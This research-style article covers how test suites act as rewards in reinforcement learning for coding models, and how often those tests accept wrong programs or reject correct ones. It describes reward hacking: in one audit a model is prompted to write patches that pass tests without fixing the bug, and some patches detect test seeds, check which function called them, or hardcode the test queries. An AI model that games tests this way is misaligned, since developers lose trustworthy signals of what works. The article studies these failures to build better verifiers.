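# Verifier accuracy and the gains from reinforcement learning on code

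## How do automatic tests turn into a training signal for coding models?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a method for improving a language model after its initial training on text. The model attempts a task, a program checks the attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for this later stage of training, introduced the name. It kept the training procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, a second neural network that scores each answer, with an ordinary checking function. For a mathematics problem, the function can compare the final answer with an answer key. Two correct programs can look completely different, so for code the function runs the program on some inputs and checks the output.

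In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging generated programs by whether they pass tests, partly because human developers judge code this way. The alternative at the time was to measure how closely a program's text matched a reference solution, but they found that wrong programs often matched better than correct ones.

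A *verifier* is an automatic procedure that decides whether an answer earns reward. For code, it is usually a test suite, which is a set of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should produce. The Chinese company DeepSeek made training with verifiers popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used fixed rules and test cases for reasoning tasks and avoided neural reward models there. DeepSeek said it avoided them because of reward hacking, in which a model under long training tends to find bad answers that the neural reward model rates highly. A month earlier, the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checks, including test cases for problems from the practice site LeetCode, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Such checks are plausibly more resistant than neural reward models, but a wrong program can still pass a test suite because the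 suite covers only a finite list of inputs, written by a person or a model.

### One problem, eight programs

*HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder as an example. The task is roughly to take a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, add up the products of every pair, and print the remainder after dividing the total by 1,000,000,007. The obvious program uses two nested loops to visit every pair, but 200,000 numbers make about 20 billion pairs, so it runs out of time. The intended solution squares the sum of the numbers, subtracts the sum of their squares and halves the result, which takes a single pass through the list.

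The model being trained, called the *policy*, receives the problem statement and writes eight separate solutions. They differ because the software samples each word with some randomness. Each complete attempt, including any reasoning before the program, is called a *rollout*.

Next the verifier runs the eight programs, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a faulty or malicious program from harming the machine. Each test case consists of an input and a check on the output. Often the check is a plain comparison with what a known-correct program printed. To earn a reward of 1, a program has to pass every test within the time limit, and anything less earns 0. A program that handles 38 of 39 inputs properly gets the same zero as one that crashes on the first. (He and colleagues average 39 tests per problem and stop at the first failure. Checking a program takes them about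 five seconds, a small cost next to generating the rollouts and updating the model.)

Suppose two of the eight programs use the single-pass formula and pass the tests, while the other six fail for various reasons, and assume for now that the test results are always correct.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since nearly every attempt at an easy problem earns it. The training algorithm has to compare each rollout's reward with the policy's usual reward on the same problem. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard algorithm, estimates that usual reward with an extra neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which requires less computation because it uses the group's average reward instead.

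For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the *advantage* of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the example, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct program therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the total upward push on the two correct programs equals the total downward push on the other six.

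GRPO then changes the policy's parameters. It assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (word or word fragment) in that rollout. The update raises the probability of those tokens in that context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to push a rollout's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value at sampling. A penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, though some projects, including that of He and colleagues, omit it.

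This signal is coarse. If the reasoning behind a correct program includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Among the six failures, a near miss and complete nonsense both get −0.58. The tests contribute only a pass or fail verdict, and the algorithm has no other information to correct that verdict if it is wrong.

The size of the push also depends on how rare success was. If only one program in eight passes, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If seven pass, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65. With an even split, passes get +1 and failures get −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. Some later variants drop the division, which would leave the correct programs in the example at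 +0.75 and the failures at −0.25. The drawback, according to the textbook, is that hard problems with only a few successes then count for less, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, so useful training problems are the ones it solves some of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that groups with all passes or all failures are common even with a perfect verifier.

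DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement alone, for 10,400 steps. At each step it sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts across mathematics, code and logic. That is too many for people to read, so the grading has to be automatic.

### The two kinds of mistake

The slow nested-loop program from the AtCoder problem shows how a verdict can be wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, wrote exactly this program, as He and colleagues found. AtCoder's official tests reject it because it takes too long. The tests in TACO, an earlier public collection of contest problems, accept it because they use only short lists for this problem, which the nested loops can process in time. This is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the verifier accepts.

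The opposite case comes from an easier AtCoder problem, which requires dividing one number by another with an allowed error of one thousandth. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same family wrote a correct program that prints ten decimal places. TACO's checker rejects the program because it compares the printed text with the stored answer character by character, and the two differ. A correct program that the verifier rejects is called a *false negative*.

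To call either of these a mistake, we have to compare it with the *reference verdict*, the best available judgment of whether a program is correct. For contest problems, this verdict normally comes from the contest site's own judge. The judge's tests are often secret, which is one reason training sets need substitute tests.

Reference verdicts let us count a test suite's errors. For example, a suite might check 100 programs, of which 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. If it accepts 18 of the correct programs and 12 of the wrong ones, it accepts 30 in total and rejects 70.

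| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Wrong programs that the tests accept | 12 |
| False negatives | Correct programs that the tests reject | 2 |
| Precision | Share of accepted programs that are correct | 18 of 30 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of correct programs that the tests accept | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong programs that the tests accept | 12 of 80 = 15% |
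| False-negative rate | Share of correct programs that the tests reject | 2 of 20 = 10% |

Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but precision also depends on how many of the programs are wrong. In the example, a false-positive rate of only 15% means that two out of every five rewards go to a wrong program, because so many of the programs were wrong to begin with.

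Precision therefore depends on the policy as well as on the tests. If both error rates stay the same and the policy improves until 50 of its 100 programs are correct, the tests accept 45 correct programs and on average 7.5 wrong ones, so precision rises to about 86%. On a hard problem where only 5 in 100 programs are correct, the same error rates give a precision of 24%. Some widely used test suites accept more wrong programs than correct ones on difficult problems. Real error rates will also shift as the policy changes, since a better policy makes different mistakes. A precision figure means little unless it is reported with the policy and problems it was measured on.

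GRPO cannot tell an accepted wrong program from a correct one, so it reinforces both.

### Where the verifier enters training

Reinforcement learning requires a verifier to accept or reject every rollout. Training shifts the policy toward accepted programs and away from rejected ones, and the updated policy then generates the next batch. Verifier errors can therefore compound. If the tests accept a certain kind of wrong program, the policy generates more of that kind, so the next batch contains more wrong programs that the tests accept.

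*Self-distillation* is simpler. The model writes solutions to a collection of problems, a verifier usually discards those that fail, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce the rest. With the filter, the procedure is also called rejection sampling. In its basic form, the verifier acts once on a fixed set of programs, and rejected programs are dropped without training the model to avoid them. Precision here is the share of the resulting training set that is correct. With the suite in the table, 12 of the 30 programs in that set would be wrong. Low recall makes the training set smaller and may also skew it toward the kinds of correct programs that the tests accept.

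*Teacher distillation* also fine-tunes on written solutions, but a stronger model, the teacher, writes them. The verifier is optional, since a developer can either filter the teacher's solutions with tests or train on all of them. Without tests, the correctness of the data depends entirely on the teacher.

A single project may use all of these. The main DeepSeek-R1 model went through reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also distilled the result into several smaller models. It can therefore be hard to tell which use of the verifier made a finished model good or bad, so experiments that isolate one use are more informative than reports on whole pipelines.

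### Measuring the gain

Nearly all relevant experiments report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Larger values of *k* show whether the model can solve a problem at all, even if it seldom does so on the first try.

Chen and colleagues gave the usual way to estimate it. Sample *n* programs, which must be at least *k*, count the number *c* that are correct, and work out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would contain no correct program. Subtract that from one:

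$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over all problems. For the eight programs above, with two correct, pass@1 is 25%. There are 70 ways to pick four programs out of eight, and 15 of them miss both correct ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, about 79%. (The tempting shortcut of 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 68%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.) The gap between small and large *k* can be very wide. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in its benchmark with one sample each, and 70.2% with a hundred. Training can move the two ends by different amounts, or even in opposite directions, so a claim that a model "improved" needs the value of *k* attached.

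Measuring pass@k also requires a set of problems, preferably ones the model has never seen. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its release date, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after the model's training data ends. One DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023 than on earlier ones, a sign that its training data had contained some of the older problems. By May 2024 the benchmark held 511 problems from the preceding year's contests, and later releases added more.

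LiveCodeBench judges correctness by running tests, about 17 per problem in that set of 511, so the benchmark is itself a verifier. For AtCoder problems, it uses the site's official hidden tests. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs, and for recent problems they added some failing cases from the site's grader. They also excluded problems that accept more than one correct answer, which avoids the most common cause of false negatives. The benchmark is probably more reliable than a typical test suite used for training, but a small difference between two scores could still be partly due to the benchmark's errors.

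### The open question

Better tests produce more accurate rewards almost by definition, but whether more accurate rewards produce a better coding model is an empirical question. Reinforcement learning averages over a huge number of test verdicts, so scattered errors might have little effect. Alternatively, the policy might learn to produce the incorrect programs that the tests accept.

Saying that verifier accuracy governs the gains from reinforcement learning means that more accurate tests would produce a better model in a controlled comparison. In that comparison, the same starting model is trained twice on the same problems with the same amount of compute, and only the tests differ. The resulting models are then judged by independent tests that neither run used for training.

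Each condition rules out a misleading result. The problems have to stay the same because a new dataset with better tests often brings more problems or different ones, which can improve a model on their own. Compute has to match because a noisy verifier might only slow learning down, in which case the worse run would catch up with more training. The tests for the final comparison have to be independent because the same programs earn more reward under a lenient suite, and a model's score on its training tests can rise without the model getting any better at programming.

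Researchers disagree about how accurate a verifier needs to be. Gupta and Joshi's survey found that some studies consider an imperfect verifier good enough, while others report that noisy training data is destructive. Studies also give conflicting advice on whether to put precision first or weigh both false positives and false negatives. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

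## How accurate are the tests that serve as rewards?

To measure a test suite's accuracy, researchers need many programs and a reference verdict on each. Programs are easy to generate, but the verdicts are harder to get.

He and colleagues gathered both for 1,253 contest problems, 653 from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. Three models wrote ten programs for each problem: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team ran the AtCoder programs on an archived copy of the official tests, which AtCoder used to publish, and submitted the Codeforces programs to the site by hand. They then scored three test suites against the resulting verdicts: TACO, CodeContests (released in 2022 with the AlphaCode system), and their own HardTests, in which a language model writes programs that generate the inputs.

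The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese contest site that grades problems from 1 to 7.

| Difficulty | TACO precision | TACO recall | CodeContests precision | CodeContests recall | HardTests precision | HardTests recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.4% | 79.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 63.9% | 85.7% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
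| 3 | 53.8% | 65.5% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 70.8% | 75.4% |
| 4 and above | 17.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 100% | 55.9% | 95.0% |

Nearly every program the test suites accept on the easiest problems is correct, but more than four out of five that TACO accepts on the hardest problems are wrong. HardTests has a much higher precision on the hardest problems, 55.9%, but a policy trained on it would still get almost half of its rewards there for wrong programs.

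The bottom row is based on very few correct programs, because a 7B model seldom solves such problems. In its AtCoder half, the percentages are consistent with only 15 correct programs. TACO accepted 13 of them and 37 wrong programs, while HardTests accepted 14 of them and 10 wrong ones, so the sampling error on HardTests' precision is nearly 20 points either way. In the Codeforces half, the team submitted to the site only 5% of the programs on which the three suites agreed, compared with 50% of those on which they conflicted, so a mistake shared by all three had only about a one in twenty chance of being found. HardTests is clearly more precise than TACO on these programs, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

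HardTests' advantage also depends on who wrote the programs. He and colleagues repeated the test with human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems, ten per problem. Averaged over the difficulty levels, TACO had higher precision than HardTests (81.5% to 79.1%), though HardTests kept its lead in recall (93.0% to 80.8%). Their explanation is that less skilled programmers more often write programs that are logically right but too slow, the mistake HardTests catches best. Of the wrong programs from the three models, 30.0% were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human ones.

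### Why precision collapses on hard problems

On the hardest problems, the same TACO tests have a precision of 17.8% for the 7B model, 34.1% for the 14B model and 63.3% for GPT-4o. Most of the difference probably comes from how often each model writes a correct solution.

Let *p* be the share of the policy's programs that are correct, *R* the recall of the tests and *F* their false-positive rate. Then

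$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The tests in the earlier example had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 15%, which gave a precision of about 86% when half the programs were correct. If only 2% of 1,000 programs are correct, the same tests accept 18 correct programs and 147 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 11%.

Passing these tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by *R*/*F*, which is 0.90/0.15, or six. A pass therefore raises even odds to 6 to 1, but raises odds of 1 to 49 only to 6 to 49. To reach 90% precision, a suite with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of at most 10% when half the programs are correct, and at most about 0.2% when 2% are correct.

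Low precision on hard problems is a particular problem for GRPO, which reinforces a program most strongly when it passes and the rest of its group fails. At the rates above, if the policy writes a correct program 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains on average about 1.2 wrong programs that pass the tests and 0.14 correct programs that pass.

A verifier's error rates can shift as a policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model writing them became stronger. That verifier was not a test suite, and a test suite's error rates might shift less. Still, a shift in this direction would offset some of the precision gained when a policy is right more often.

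The base rate also helps with two older figures that papers on this subject often repeat. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, estimated a "false positive rate" of 60% for APPS, an earlier public collection of programming problems, and 4% for CodeContests. These are shares of accepted programs that are wrong, so in the terms used here they imply precisions of 40% and 96%. The researchers took 50 problems per dataset that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. Counting programs that are correct but too slow, the shares rise to 70% and 46%. (He and colleagues quote the 46% as if it covered slow programs alone, but it includes the 4%.)

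The 60% comes from only 50 programs, so it could easily be off by a dozen points. The model also had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. When a model can barely solve a problem, more attempts give it more chances to produce a wrong program that passes the tests, and the AlphaCode paper notes that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false positive rate. The same tests would have a different precision in an ordinary training run with 8 or 16 rollouts per problem.

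### Where the errors come from

A test suite accepts a wrong program when none of its inputs exposes the fault. For example, one small problem in He and colleagues' instructions to their test-writing model is to decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" to every even number is wrong only for the number 2. Twenty inputs drawn at random would include a 2 about 18% of the time, so most such suites would accept the program.

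Slow programs pass when the test inputs are too small or too ordinary. He et al. give the example of a tree algorithm whose running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth. A random tree of 100,000 nodes is typically only tens of levels deep, so the algorithm needs a few million steps and finishes quickly. If the 100,000 nodes form a single chain, the depth is also 100,000 and the algorithm needs about 10 billion steps. A large random tree therefore doesn't expose the fault, and whoever writes the tests has to think of including a chain.

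Public datasets contain few large inputs because Codeforces does not show the full text of tests longer than roughly 400 characters, as the AlphaCode paper explains. Anyone collecting tests from the site therefore gets mainly short ones. CodeContests also includes many tests made by small random changes to existing inputs. The added tests and some filtering cut the share of accepted programs that were logically wrong from 62% to 4%, but many slow programs still passed.

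Language models that write test inputs directly are similarly limited because they cannot reliably type out a list of 100,000 numbers. When He and colleagues kept only the short inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, precision for the 7B model on the hardest problems was 8.0%. Adding larger inputs from generator programs raised it to 47.7%, and then adding inputs aimed at particular weak approaches raised it to 55.9%. At difficulty 2, the targeted inputs accounted for most of the gain, raising precision from 53.2% to 95.0%.

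Correct programs can also fail because some problems have several valid outputs. One Codeforces problem gives a range of numbers and asks for any two different numbers in it such that one divides the other. A verifier that compares text with a stored answer rejects every valid pair except the stored one. The remedy is a checker, a small program that tests whether an output satisfies the problem's conditions, and He and colleagues found that about a quarter of their problems needed one. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several test collections with and without checkers. In every collection, the checkers let more correct programs pass, but they also let slightly more wrong ones through.

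The stored answers can also be wrong. Test builders normally get them by running a program they believe to be correct, but for 6.6% of the problems that He and colleagues tried to process, all of these programs were faulty. When no trusted program exists, some projects take a vote among the outputs of several model-written solutions. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains on synthetic contest problems, checked this method on 500 tasks with known answers, and a vote among eight solutions gave the wrong output 5.27% of the time. A program has to pass every test, so a single wrong answer causes every correct program to be rejected, and only programs that share the mistake can be rewarded. If such errors were independent, only about a third of 20-test suites would be free of them. In practice they probably cluster on hard problems, which would leave more suites without errors.

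A test input can be invalid under the problem's own rules, for example because it contains a number larger than the statement allows, and a correct program may then crash. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) estimated in *CodeHacker* that only 71% of the inputs in CodeContests and 82% of those in TACO are valid, compared with 97% in HardTests. When they removed the invalid inputs from a related collection, slightly more correct programs passed, but so did slightly more wrong ones, because some had been failing only because of those inputs.

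Tests with time limits can accept programs that are too slow or reject correct ones. On a Codeforces problem about paths through a tree of up to 100,000 nodes, another test-writing method produced trees of at most eight nodes, and its tests accepted three programs that were too slow. HardTests rejected those three but also rejected a correct program, which ran out of time on the researchers' machine. The HardTests paper suggests using slightly smaller inputs, or processors closer to those of the contest site. Shi and colleagues copied the Codeforces compiler setup so that their timings would match the site's.

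Adding more tests does not fix all of these problems. *CodeContests+*, a rebuilt version of CodeContests, comes in several sizes. Cai and colleagues found that going from about 25 tests per problem to about 97 raised the share of wrong programs it rejects from 86.0% to 89.4%, but lowered the share of correct programs it accepts from 85.7% to 83.8%. Each added test may catch a fault that the others miss, but it may also be faulty itself. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from major programming competitions, also warns against treating the number of tests as a measure of quality, because large volumes of random data still miss special cases.

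### Rival measurements

Other teams have measured the same suites and disagree with He and colleagues, sometimes by a lot. They report recall (the share of correct programs accepted) and the share of wrong programs rejected, which are easier to compare across studies than precision. *CodeContests+* (2025) popularized treating low acceptance of correct programs as a sign mainly of faulty tests, and low rejection of wrong programs as a sign mainly of missing tests.

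Shi and colleagues tested C++ programs for 2,000 problems, half of which need a special checker. Cai and colleagues used a pool of about 11 million solutions. Each cell in the table below gives correct programs accepted, then wrong programs rejected.

| Suite | Shi and colleagues, ordinary problems | Shi and colleagues, special-checker problems | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 99.0% / 76.3% | 84.7% / 77.7% | 85.2% / 81.5% |
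| TACO | 96.5% / 83.7% | 82.7% / 85.5% | not measured |
| HardTests | 98.3% / 79.3% | 86.6% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 89.2% |
| CodeContests+ (smallest size) | 96.0% / 85.7% | 96.6% / 84.0% | 85.7% / 86.0% |

HardTests rejects fewer wrong programs than TACO in Shi and colleagues' data. This may not contradict the original result, because the programs in these pools are mostly human contest submissions, and He and colleagues had also found TACO slightly more precise on human programs.

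The recall figures are harder to reconcile. HardTests accepts 98.3% of correct programs on ordinary problems in one study and 68.1% overall in the other. Cai and colleagues suspect that the suite's emphasis on edge cases makes it reject correct programs. However, Shi and colleagues measured a repaired version of the suite, after removing all inputs that broke the problem's rules and supplying their own improved checkers. Differences in checkers, machines and time limits could plausibly explain much of the gap, though neither study tests this. Each of the three teams was also promoting its own test suite and found it the best overall.

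### Tests for whole software projects

Coding agents also train on real software projects, which have no official judge as contest problems do. The model receives a code base with a reported issue and has to write a patch that resolves it. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, takes issues that developers have already fixed and uses the tests that came with the fix. These tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own patch, called the *gold patch*. Developers write such tests to confirm one particular fix, not to determine whether every possible patch is correct.

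*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often these tests can accept a wrong patch. It covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. For each task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then compared every passing patch with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

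Fourteen tasks had a passing "exploit", but that comparison showed that on three of them the supposed exploit was the correct fix. Removing these leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The paper's first version reported 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi's survey gives a figure close to that. One of the remaining exploits checks which function called it and behaves differently inside two particular tests.

A rerun with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed that the rate depends heavily on the attacker. The Sonnet 5.5 rows below are averages over three runs.

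| Attacking model | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | Same, on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A policy in training would not have access to the gold patch, so the last row best matches its situation. The right-hand column is the stricter reading, because a patch that differs from the developers' fix on some unrelated input may be a good alternative. The sample is small and comes from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. The evidence is even more limited for R2E-Gym, an open collection of training tasks, where the tests for between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch.

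These percentages count tasks on which a wrong patch *can* pass when a capable model is trying to produce one. They are not false-positive rates, because a model that is trying to fix the bug may seldom write such a patch. Rajan therefore also looked at patches that tests had already selected as training data. SWE-smith, a project that plants bugs in real code, released 5,016 recorded attempts whose patches had passed the tests and which were used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the gold fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the gold fix on an input the issue describes, but many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. A model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4% to 8.7%.

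The same method found 5.4% wrong fixes in R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. One of the wrong patches in the SWE-smith data checks for the tests' random-number seeds and returns answers from a prepared table. Others are incomplete, such as one that loads 400 of 589 components. Models made all of these judgments without human labels, and by a second reviewing model's judgments, the SWE-smith share would have been above 10%. Even so, the implied precision is around 90% or higher, far above TACO's 17.8% on hard contest problems. The difference is probably due partly to a higher base rate of correct solutions, since developers tend to build such datasets from tasks their models can often solve.

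### Repairing the tests

Tests that a model writes to strengthen a weak suite can themselves be wrong. Rajan had a model write new tests for the tasks with known exploits and ran each one on the gold patch, which should pass any valid test. The gold patch failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. The faults were ordinary, such as importing from the wrong location or asserting the opposite of what the documentation says. If these tests had gone into a training set, they would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

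Having another model review the new tests did not solve the problem. This judge assessed whether each test would block the exploit it targeted, but only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the code were right. In the cleanest comparison, the judge marked 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, and running the code confirmed only one of those repairs.

Repairing the tests worked much better once Rajan required every new test to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong one. A later, larger search of the SWE-smith data brought the total to 324 wrong patches, and 290 of them now have a test that meets both conditions. So do all 9 found in the Nvidia sample. These tests reject the patches they were written for, but other wrong patches may still pass.

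### What benchmark maintainers have found

Most of Rajan's audit concerns incorrect patches that pass, but maintainers have often worried more about correct patches that fail. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software, reports that 93 annotators examined 1,699 tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and kept 500. The annotators looked only for tests that reject valid patches. According to *RoboBugBench*, later studies found that 77% of the tasks in the screened set have tests that accept at least one incorrect patch.

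Even the screening for unfair tests missed many of them. Rajan reports that OpenAI published an audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. This share should not be extended to all 500 tasks, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a task look hard, so faulty tests will be concentrated among the hard tasks. The same effect could matter in training, because developers sometimes choose problems by how rarely a model solves them.

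OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken. The benchmark's maintainers have since published a cleaned edition. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two audits. In one, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests. In the other, a second model read the logs of failed attempts to decide whether the task or the model attempting it had caused the failure. Together the audits flagged 200 of 731 tasks. Some had tests that required names or files the instructions never mentioned, and others had tests that contradicted the instructions or left part of the change unchecked. The new edition keeps 642 tasks. Rajan gives a larger total, reporting that the whole effort repaired or retired 480 tasks and took 404 hours of engineers' time.

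Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the cleaned edition, giving Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each with the tests hidden and one with them visible. On 23 tasks, a wrong patch passed. One of these patches contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests instead of code to rewrite database queries in general.

Estimates vary widely on how often models submit such patches when they are simply trying to score well. On DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. A separate audit called TestJack, which writes new tests for requirements a patch may have missed, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from different standards for what counts as wrong. In Rajan's data, 542 of the 1,344 patches, about 40%, gave a different answer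 from the reference on something the instructions specify, but Rajan's reviewing models discarded nearly all of these as harmless or uncertain.

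## Does training on better tests produce a better coding model?

Six research teams have trained the same model on two or more test suites and compared the results. The suite that looked more accurate usually produced the better model, but the gap was mostly only one or two points. Only one team repeated its runs to find out how much of the gap was luck.

### HardTests against TACO

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, with GRPO on about 5,000 contest problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO. They did two runs with the same settings, once with each dataset's tests. HardTests had been far more precise than TACO at judging a 7B model's programs for hard problems, so the two sets of tests probably differed widely in accuracy in these runs.

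The team took the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, with all programs in C++.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Problems solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.48% | 56.19% | 59 |
| Trained on TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% | 60 |
| Trained on HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% | 68 |

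The last column, calculated from the percentages, shows a pass@10 gap of eight problems between the two trained models. How much that gap means depends on how many problems only one of the models solved. If the HardTests model solved eight that the TACO model missed, and the TACO model solved none that the HardTests model missed, luck is an unlikely explanation, because eight fair coins all land the same way less than 1% of the time. If the split was 14 to 6, luck would produce a split at least that lopsided about 12% of the time. He and colleagues do not report the split, but each model probably solved some problems that the other missed, because ten tries are a noisy measure. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has only a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

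The pass@1 gap between the HardTests and TACO models is 2.5 points, or about 26 programs out of 1,050 if each model wrote ten per problem. By the same count, the HardTests model beat the untrained model by only ten programs, and the TACO model fell short of the untrained model by 16. Nearly all of the improvement is in pass@10, which is also odd because GRPO rewards single attempts, and pass@1 is the score that measures them.

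Chance also affects training, because two runs on identical tests sample different rollouts and produce different models. The paper's appendix lists the learning rate, batch size and hardware but no seeds (the numbers that fix a run's randomness), repeats or error bars, so each row of the table presumably comes from one run. The results favor HardTests, but they can't show how large the benefit would be on average. They also don't show that TACO's tests harm a model, since a second run could easily reverse a drop of 1.5 points.

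He and colleagues also note that validation reward was generally higher during the HardTests run, which they take as a sign of better rewards. If each run scored its validation programs with its own tests, a simpler explanation is that HardTests accepts more of the correct programs, which raises the reward even if the model is no better.

### A preregistered experiment on short Python tasks

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the comparison with far more statistical care but on much easier tasks. Zhang preregistered the study, writing down the main question, the number of runs and the criterion for success before seeing any results.

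The tasks come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang rewarded one set of runs for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. The extra tests replaced the originals, and for 313 of the 378 exercises the two sets of runs had no tests in common.

Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, five times on each test suite. Each run used GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps, with groups of eight rollouts. Each trained model wrote eight programs for each of 292 unseen tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark. Zhang graded all of these programs with the extra tests, so any quirk in those tests should favor the models that trained on them.

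Even so, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The preregistered question was whether weak tests reduced performance by less than 1.5 points. Zhang's upper bound on the reduction, at 95% confidence, is 0.75 points, and five other calculations give bounds below 1.1.

But the 1.5-point margin was large compared with the models' gains. Both sets of models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points over all 292 tasks. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain. Even a loss of 0.75 points, which is consistent with the data, would be more than a third of it. Zhang acknowledges that five runs per suite cannot reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

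Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For both models, the upper bound over all the unseen tasks was again below 1.5 points, although Llama's results on MBPP alone were too noisy to put the bound that low. These repeats are valuable because nearly all other research on verifier errors uses Qwen models.

### What the weak tests paid for

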